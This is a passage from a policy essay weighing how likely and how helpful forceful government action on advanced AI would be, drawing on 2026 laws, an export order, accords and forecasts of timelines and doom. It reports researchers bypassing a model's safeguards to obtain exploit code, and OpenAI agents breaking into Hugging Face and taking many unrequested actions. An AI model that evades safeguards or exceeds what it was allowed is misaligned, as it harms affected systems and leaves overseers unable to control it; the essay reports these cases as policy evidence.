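American states have mostly required companies to disclose what they are doing. Tam outlines the main laws in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers safety plans and incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These laws could give a later regulator the information it needs to intervene, but they don't establish a licensing system or impose a halt.

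Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three serious bills then under discussion. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's systems become more capable. In effect, officials could ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

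The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029. An advocate who expects dangerous systems in 2028 should therefore count on little from the Act besides its emergency powers.

### The export order of June 2026

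The US government has shown that it can take an advanced AI system out of use in an evening. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model (one of the most capable available). Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes it as the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations until then.

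The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

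A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. While the order was in force, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

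The order is evidence that governments may act forcefully, since officials acted before anyone had reported serious harm and the company obeyed at once. It gives less reason to expect them to act well. The rule was based on nationality but shut out Americans too, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Still, Anthropic ended up with better safeguards, and officials gained influence over future releases. Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the flaw minor.

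Whether the order counts as forceful intervention is debatable. It was binding, but it restricted the use of two finished models for less than three weeks and did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. Its indirect effects may have been larger. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI limited the release of its next model under pressure from the administration. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the government was choosing which organisations could use restricted models from both companies. The White House called participation voluntary, but Constantin's sources disagreed.

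### Voluntary commitments and diplomacy

Most other federal measures in 2026 relied on the companies' agreement. In June President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. The administration finalised the details in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how demanding the tests were.

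On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promise in the one-page document to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

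CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Missing these deadlines would embarrass a company but would not bring a penalty. If the companies meet them, regulators may later find it easier to turn the promises into law.

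The government also created two new bodies, neither with a mandate to halt AI development. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force aims to coordinate prosecutions, prevent misuse and advise on proposals that support innovation "without burdensome regulation".

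The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the governments to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November. Before a later summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The reporting channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but limiting development would require a different agreement, with obligations and a way to check compliance.

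Cooperation with allies also has limits. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the administration wanted to secure American systems before British officials could test new models. This may be prudent, but it leaves allied governments less able to judge a shared danger.

### Did the summer's incidents bring forceful action?

People who hope governments will intervene often expect them to act once AI does visible harm. An early test came in July 2026, when many of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other incidents followed. Parekh reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for.

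In the following months the US government produced the accord, set up the two task forces and opened an investigation through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. None of these steps stopped a company from building or training a more powerful model, though OpenAI had itself paused training twice since July.

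The most forceful federal action of the year therefore came before the break-in, in response to a flaw that had apparently hurt nobody. One likely explanation is that officials already had a law that fitted the Fable 5 case. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but no comparable law covers an American company losing control of its own system. Officials may also have found foreign hackers easier to imagine than software acting against instructions. If these explanations are right, visible harm will bring forceful action sooner when it resembles a threat governments already have powers to fight.

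The test was weak because the incidents damaged companies and their systems but did not cause mass casualties. The ozone treaty came two years after the ozone hole was discovered, so five months without a statute is not surprising.

Politics did change during those months. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The wording doesn't separate fear of dangerous AI from complaints about electricity bills, so the result doesn't show support for a halt.

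Congress's new Democratic majority will struggle to restrain AI if Trump resists. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some might agree, since the SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor. AP also found no clear consensus on which proposals should become law or on whether federal rules should replace state rules.

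### Arguments about whether governments will act

Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023) that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than many AI safety advocates had expected, and he forecast a strong response from society. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, a safety summit in Britain, a statement by leading scientists about extinction risk, hearings in Congress and an open letter calling for a pause. All of this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless, so he saw reason to expect more as the technology advanced.

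Three years later, his forecast looks accurate about attention to AI but poor about binding action. AI now comes up regularly in polls, elections and congressional hearings. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the legislation that seemed imminent in 2023 never passed. Public concern can grow for years without producing a law, particularly when one official can block legislation.

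One reply to Barnett suggested that AI safety advocates underrate governments because many belong to a libertarian, techno-optimist culture around San Francisco. That may explain why some dismissed government action before studying it, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

Pessimists often cite gain-of-function research. In a forum debate after the pandemic began, one participant asked how anyone could expect governments to respond helpfully to AGI when they were still funding experiments on dangerous viruses, which would be much easier to stop. The example became less one-sided in May 2025, when Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, although this came more than five years after COVID-19 appeared.

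Another participant answered that the United States had already accepted large costs to keep advanced AI chips from China, which it had never done over virus research. Later events weaken this reply without refuting it, since the chip policy has been forceful at times but its direction has depended on lobbying and scandal. In December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, the administration agreed to let the company sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. In November, during a scandal over a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad.

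A third view was that governments will certainly react to AI, but nobody can yet say whether the reaction will help, do harm or be more or less random. Its proponent considered the quality of the reaction one of the most uncertain parts of the problem, and also one that people could influence. The negotiations over Fable 5 support him to some extent, since a few weeks of talks turned a blanket restriction into a narrower agreement on safeguards. People can also influence it through details of law. For example, AI companies that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, and legislators could remove that obstacle without forcing anyone to do anything.

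If advocates can influence how well governments intervene, they have an alternative to gambling on an unpredictable official. They could help draft a sensible bill before the next frightening incident, after which politicians will be looking for something to pass.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that government involvement alone would improve matters, and say that everything depends on how governments get involved and how soon. They criticise the head of Google for suggesting that humanity is more likely to rally against the danger the greater it is. In their view, he was counting on other people to solve a problem that his own company was making worse. They add that winning a race to build superintelligent AI is useless if nobody can control the winner's system. A government could therefore intervene on a huge scale, with money, secrecy and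 military urgency, and still make doom more likely.

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence is out of date. They wrote in 2025 that governments had not come close to a serious response, but by December 2026 members of Congress had drafted bills aimed directly at AI systems that improve themselves, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their distinction between government involvement and useful involvement still stands, because politicians who understand the danger may choose to race anyway.

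### Would forceful action help?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that forceful restrictions on AI companies would have large downsides and few benefits. They say extraordinary interventions bypass normal government, tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, and tend to burden companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products. The June order had all three features. It relied on an existing legal power, but Anthropic received it as a private letter, with no public hearing or detailed explanation.

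Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that AI requires no material like enriched uranium that governments could control. Developers everywhere know the basic techniques, and by their estimate, models whose weights anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict downloadable models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. Each new technology with similar risks would bring calls for similar restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investing in resilience instead, by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix flaws in their software, and by having companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences.

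This argument is strongest against attempts to stop criminals from obtaining a capability that already exists, and it applies less well to doom. Better-defended hospitals would make a takeover by AI systems somewhat harder, but nobody knows whether any defence would hold against systems that outperform the defenders. Restrictions on training would also come earlier than restrictions on release. Building the most capable systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than a copied file. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure but doubt that they delay the spread of capabilities for long.

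If rivals are only a few months behind, a halt by one country would soon lose its value unless they stopped too. A few months could still be worth having if researchers were close to solving a safety problem or diplomats were close to an agreement.

Governments may also choose badly. Resilience needs many agencies, legislatures and local bodies to work together, which the US government does poorly because so many people can block or delay a decision. An order to one company needs only a signature, so officials in a hurry will be tempted by whatever they can do alone, whether or not it addresses the danger. The difficulty of coordination also makes resilience less reliable than it sounds.

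### The risk of concentrated power

A state that can shut down any AI company can also use that power against critics and in favour of friends. In March 2026, after a failed contract negotiation with Anthropic, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) says that officials generally reserve this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never before applied it publicly to an American one. A federal judge suspended the designation, though an appeals court refused a similar request in a separate case. The courts offered some protection, but it was slow and uncertain, and the company was losing business in the meantime.

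Governments can also use their influence to help particular people. According to Lau and colleagues, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did. Their intervention had nothing to do with making AI safer.

As AI becomes more capable, officials who decide which organisations may use the most capable systems could give their own side a growing advantage in business, espionage or elections. A state takeover of laboratories would give them still more power. A permanent dictatorship that kept its AI systems under control could be a terrible loss, but it would not count as doom in the sense used here, since people would still be in charge. An advocate who judges interventions only by the chance of doom will therefore leave out this risk.

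Legislation can reduce this risk by setting public standards, allowing appeals and requiring officials to give reasons. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's existing practice into a formal licensing system. Companies would face stricter formal rules, but an official with a grudge might have less freedom than under the current arrangement, which the White House calls voluntary.

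### Ranges for likelihood and quality

Any estimate from 2% to 20% is defensible for the yearly chance that governments intervene forcefully. Over 20 years, that range implies anything from a one-in-three chance that they act to near certainty.

The recent record does little to narrow the range. If the June order was too brief and limited to count, no US intervention changed the course of AI development in the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The probability of four years without such an intervention would be 92% if the yearly chance were 2%, and 41% if it were 20%. At 50% it would be only 6%, which makes estimates far above the range hard to maintain. Counting the June order gives one case in four years, which suggests a yearly chance slightly above the range.

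Older cases suggest that the yearly chance of governments acting is somewhere in the middle. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning about CFCs, which would be the average wait if the chance were about 8% a year. But the treaty is famous partly because governments did eventually act, so 8% is probably too high for warnings in general.

Stricter definitions give much lower estimates. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on AI policy, puts the chance that people prevent AGI for a very long time above 1% but below 10%, assuming that AGI is not too difficult to build and civilisation survives for a few decades. Even 10% spread over 30 years is less than 0.4% a year. A licensing law or a temporary halt is far easier to achieve, so 2% is a reasonable minimum.

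The yearly chance will also change with politics. Until January 2029, a strong federal law probably needs either Trump's signature or many Republicans in Congress to vote against him, which favours the lower half of the range. Executive orders are less predictable. Few people would have forecast in May 2026 that an administration hostile to regulation would take two leading models offline in June.

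How well governments would act is even harder to predict than whether they would act forcefully. Of the four historical cases and the encryption controls, the ozone treaty clearly worked, the encryption controls clearly failed, and the other three had mixed or unknown results. The success rate is therefore 20% if those three count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. AI does not closely resemble any of these cases, and it lacks both the kind of substitutes that helped with ozone and a material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. A reasonable range for the chance that forceful action makes survival more likely is therefore 20% to 70%.

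Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives a 4% chance of a helpful intervention within ten years, and multiplying the high ends gives 62%. But the chance that governments act and the chance that their action helps may not be independent. A terrifying accident would make action more likely, but officials might then copy the June order and restrict whatever they could reach first. If Congress already had a well-designed bill waiting, the same accident could make action both more likely and better.

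New evidence could narrow these ranges fairly soon. A president signing a law that lets the government block AI models would rule out the lowest estimates of the yearly chance. If an AI accident killed many people and governments responded with only another voluntary pledge, the highest estimates would no longer be credible.

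## Choosing estimates of timelines and doom

Judging a policy that increases variance requires four estimates: the yearly chance that governments intervene, the quality of that intervention, the time left, and the chance of survival if governments do nothing. Published estimates are easy to find, but most are of slightly different quantities from the ones needed here.

### Timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the shortest timelines and explains them in unusual detail. Its main milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland, meaning that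 each thought an automated coder 50% likely by then. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecast dates slightly earlier.

Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from his estimate that AI now makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast. He assumes that the excess of this speedup over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when the speedup reaches 20. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The starting speedup is uncertain. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thinks was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 would move the forecast to spring 2030. Two other methods, based on the length of tasks AI can complete and on AI companies' revenue, give similar dates. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three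 methods, and they admit that they may have favoured values that fit their existing views.

Larger groups mostly give later dates for more demanding milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions from about 1,800 people on one question about general AI and 1,900 on another. AI Impacts ran the survey for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and 10% responded.

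| Source | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, a harder set of tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
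| AI Impacts, December 2024 | All occupations can be automated | 2098 |

The 2050 date assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median would be later. The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and wording explain part of it.

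### Which milestone matters

None of these forecasts gives the date when AI becomes able to cause doom. The automated coder milestone probably comes too early, because such a system might still need people to decide what to research. Automation of every occupation comes too late, because an AI system wouldn't have to lay bricks or cut hair to take control of armies and economies. The AI Futures Project's later milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to what the argument needs, though systems that excelled at hacking and designing viruses could become dangerous before they matched experts at everything else. In August a commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was less than two and a half years away.

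Governments may also have to act well before AI becomes able to cause doom. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. He also thought making superhuman AI safe would probably take more than a year. If AI systems then improve their successors within months, a law passed after 2028 may come too late, even if nothing disastrous happens until 2030. In that case, the relevant timeline would end when intervention stops being useful.

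### Surveys of doom

The AI Impacts survey also asked about doom. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording of the survey's general question, which asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. This is close to the definition of doom used here. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

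The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Across three versions of the 2024 question, about half of respondents put doom at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. For example, answers of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the median would still be 10% if the two highest answers were both 11%.

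The 90% who didn't respond may hold different views, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew on. Some people with experience at those companies give similar or higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He gave that estimate in an interview series whose producers mostly approached people they already knew.

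Even Irving's estimate would not justify an all-or-nothing gamble with a 30% chance of success. Someone should take that gamble only if they put the default chance of doom above 70%. The mean answer in the AI Impacts survey implies an 82% chance of survival, so the gamble would reduce it by 52 percentage points.

### Whether the probabilities are usable

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of doom at all. Like long-range policy forecasts, these estimates have no record of similar past cases to draw on. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no theory supports a similar extrapolation from small AI failures to doom. That leaves personal judgement, which varies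 enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Past accuracy can't show which forecasters to trust about such rare events. The essay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster had the better score. Estimates may also be too high because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

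But an advocate who rejects all these numbers still has to choose. Accepting the 30% gamble means acting as if the default chance of survival is below 30%, while refusing it means acting as if the chance is higher. The decision depends only on which side of 30% that chance falls, so the dispute between doom estimates of 0.38% and 12% doesn't affect it. The essay's objection is therefore more damaging to supporters of the gamble, who have to defend a doom estimate above 70%. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. They object to governments using numbers that nobody can justify to the public to impose burdens on people.

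Some pessimists argue that uncertainty makes doom more likely, because people seldom succeed at something difficult that they don't understand. This is correct only if failure is the default. Suppose survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 70% chance. The chance that all five go right is 17%, and it falls to 3% if a less confident judge lowers each chance to 50%. If doom instead requires five independent safeguards to fail, each with a 30% chance, raising each chance to 50% increases the probability of doom from 0.2% to only 3%.

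The first test of a new rocket is like the first case, and commercial aviation is like the second. Pessimists need separate evidence that AI is more like the rocket. Uncertainty about politics can even favour optimism, since someone who was sure governments would do nothing should become more hopeful on realising they might do something useful.

### Counting government action twice

The most common error in using these estimates is double counting the effect of government intervention. AI Impacts doesn't ask its survey respondents to assume that governments do nothing, so a respondent who expects an effective treaty will give a lower probability of doom. Anyone who later reduces that number to allow for the treaty counts it twice.

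Suppose the default chance of survival over 20 years is 55%, as in the earlier model. The remaining 45% chance of doom already accounts for possible government intervention. An advocate who mistakes it for the chance of doom without intervention will count the benefit of intervention twice and estimate a 71% chance of survival. She will then refuse a gamble with a 60% chance of success, although it would raise the true chance of survival by five percentage points.

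Some estimates are explicitly conditional. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of doom. At a public event at Harvard, organisers added the word "unimpeded" to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and the median answer was around 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the audience was self-selected, so the added word may explain only part of the difference from the survey.

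Kokotajlo's estimates, for example, can be combined into an overall chance of doom. He told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. He and his co-authors give a 5–20% chance to something like Plan A, their proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. Even under Plan A, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If "more likely than not" means 60% without Plan A, and turning on people and total catastrophe both count as doom, the overall chance of doom is 58% if Plan A has a 5% chance and 51% if it has a 20% chance. The 51% already accounts for Plan A, so adjusting it for Plan A again would wrongly reduce it to 44%.

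On those numbers, even Kokotajlo should refuse the 30% gamble. It would be worth taking only if he thought the probability of doom without Plan A was above 73%, or above 84% if Plan A has a 20% chance.

Timeline estimates can contain the same error. If AI could become dangerous in five years, but a forecaster says ten because she expects regulation to slow it down, using ten years in the model counts the regulation twice. With the earlier inputs, this raises the default chance of survival from 26% to 38%. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, which suits a model that adds government action separately.

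### Doom and support for state involvement

Whether governments should intervene depends on how much intervention would change the chance of survival, so a high probability of doom doesn't settle the question. Someone who expects a 10% chance of survival without intervention, but 5% with it because governments would race one another, should oppose it. A far more optimistic person, who expects 80% without intervention and 95% with it, should support it.

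*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People who favour this may still disagree about who should do it. Irving thinks AI companies exaggerate their need for coordination and could stop on their own, while Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it.

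### Where the verdict changes

The table tests the all-or-nothing 30% gamble using the earlier inputs: a 5% yearly chance of intervention and a 10% chance of survival without intervention. Each cell gives the default chance of survival.

| Survival if governments intervene | 3 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11%: gamble | 14%: gamble | 16%: gamble |
| 50% | 16%: gamble | 26%: gamble | 36%: refuse |
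| 80% | 20%: gamble | 38%: refuse | 55%: refuse |

The earlier break-even point of about six and a half years applies to the bottom row. In the middle row the gamble becomes a mistake after about thirteen and a half years, and in the top row it never does.

The bottom row may be too optimistic. The chance that forceful action would help was earlier put at 20% to 70%. If helpful action raised survival to 90% and unhelpful action left it at 10%, the chance of survival after intervention would average between 26% and 66%. At 26% the gamble is always worth taking, and at 66% it becomes a mistake after about eight and a half years.

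The yearly chance of intervention matters too. At 2%, refusing is right in only one of the nine cells (20 years left and an 80% chance of survival after intervention). At 20%, it is right in five, including one with only three years left.

### Averaging over timelines

Since nobody knows how much time is left, the judge should calculate the default chance of survival for each possible timeline and average the results. Using only the median can give the wrong answer, because timeline forecasts usually have a long right tail. Dangerous AI can't arrive before today, but it could take decades. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project says its forecasters might become less confident if timelines turn out longer, because their uncertainty would cover more years.

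Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, estimates a 60% chance that an automated coder arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought that was overconfident. A rough version of his forecast is a 60% chance that the coder arrives in three years, a 20% chance that it takes six and a 20% chance that it takes twenty. The first row below is for the case where the coder is dangerous as soon as it arrives, and the second is for the case where more dangerous systems follow two years later. Both rows use an 80% chance of survival if governments intervene.

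| Timeline | Default survival at the median | Average default survival | Verdict on the 30% gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 20% | 29% | Gamble either way |
| Automated coder plus two years | 26% | 34% | Gamble at the median, refuse on average |
| Expert panel, roughly | 60% | 50% | Refuse either way |

In the second row, averaging over the timelines instead of using the median changes whether the gamble is a mistake. The median leaves out the longest timeline, which has only a 20% chance of being right but accounts for about a third of the total chance of survival. Moving the first 60% of the forecast a year earlier would lower the average only to 32%. Even a one-year delay after the automated coder would make the gamble a mistake, though only by about one percentage point.

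The third row shows that a late median can leave a substantial chance of short timelines. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days and outcompeting any human software engineer. A commenter argued that the institute had misreported the answers. The row takes that 23% at face value, assigning it to three years and the other 77% to 24 years, which matches the panel's 2050 median. The average is lower than the median suggests, but the gamble is still a mistake.

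The change of verdict in the second row also depends on how well governments act. With a 5% yearly chance of intervention, the verdict changes only if the chance of survival after they intervene is at least 69%, slightly above the range suggested earlier. With a 10% yearly chance, 47% is enough.

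## Testing actual proposals

The odds in the 30% gamble are given for illustration, but nobody knows the odds for a real proposal. Supporters of a proposal also rarely separate the claim that it widens the range of outcomes from the claim that it improves the average.

### Backing an unpredictable leader

The best-known argument for backing an unpredictable leader comes from American electoral politics, not AI policy. In *The Flight 93 Election*, Anton (2016) urged conservatives to vote for Donald Trump by comparing the United States to the hijacked airliner whose passengers fought back on 11 September 2001. "Charge the cockpit or you die," he wrote, while admitting that they might die anyway, because a leader who reached the cockpit might not know how to fly. He compared a Hillary Clinton presidency to Russian roulette with a semi-automatic pistol, which has no empty chambers, and a vote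 for Trump to playing with a revolver, which at least gives the player a chance of surviving.

This is the argument for bold moves, assuming the default path has no chance of success. Anton feared the end of the American republic as conservatives understood it. He said that conservatives had been losing for decades, that universities and the press opposed them, and that immigration was about to give Democrats a permanent majority. He accused other conservatives of contradicting themselves by predicting disaster and then proposing tax credits. But someone can consistently believe that a country is in decline and that later elections could reverse it. Anton also thought Trump had the right positions on immigration, trade and war, so he was partly arguing that Trump would improve the average outcome.

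Later events count against the idea that losing an election would be final. According to Claremont Review of Books' *The Finger in the Dike Election*, Anton again urged Americans to vote for Trump in a 2020 book subtitled *America at the Point of No Return*. Trump lost that election and won the next one, so his supporters had another chance, unlike the passengers of Flight 93. Anton's repeated appeal also illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that people who justify desperate measures rarely count how often they have done so.

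Trump's opponents also argued from variance. *Yudkowsky vs Trump*, a forum post written after the 2016 election, attributes much the same argument to Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. They thought that the existing order was fragile and that most large departures from it would be disastrous, so a candidate who mainly promised to disrupt it would very probably do great harm. Taking part in a diplomacy simulation had convinced Yudkowsky that avoiding nuclear war takes constant, skilled work.

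Their argument is about the average as well as the spread. Suppose a country scores 5 out of 10, and a disruptive leader has a 20% chance of raising it to 8 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 1. The variance rises from 0 to 7.84, and the average falls from 5 to 2.4. Someone who thinks the country needs only a 4 to survive should reject him, but someone who thinks it needs a 7 should support him, because staying at 5 would mean certain failure. Anton and Trump's opponents could therefore have agreed about how erratic Trump was and still disagreed about voting for him.

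Commenters on the forum post questioned the premise that most departures from the existing order are disasters. One doubted that there was a stable order to protect, since large changes happen whoever wins. Another said the premise holds only for people who care about everyone's welfare, and thought Trump was less likely than Clinton to come into conflict with Russia.

Some gambles offer very little even if they succeed. In *Daddy, why didn't you blog about Trump?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered Trump's Republican rival Ted Cruz almost certain to be very bad. He thought Trump might be less bad than Cruz but might also be far worse, and he endorsed Clinton.

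In *ACX Endorses Harris, Oliver, Or Stein* (2024), Alexander mostly stood by his 2016 reasoning but emphasised a different worry, that each president who broke democratic norms without punishment would encourage the next to go further. His example was Hugo Chávez, who replaced competent Venezuelan officials with loyalists until nobody could veto his bad ideas. This argument concerns average harm, but it also concerns steering, because a leader who removes capable officials makes every later mistake harder to correct.

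#### The 2024 arguments about AI

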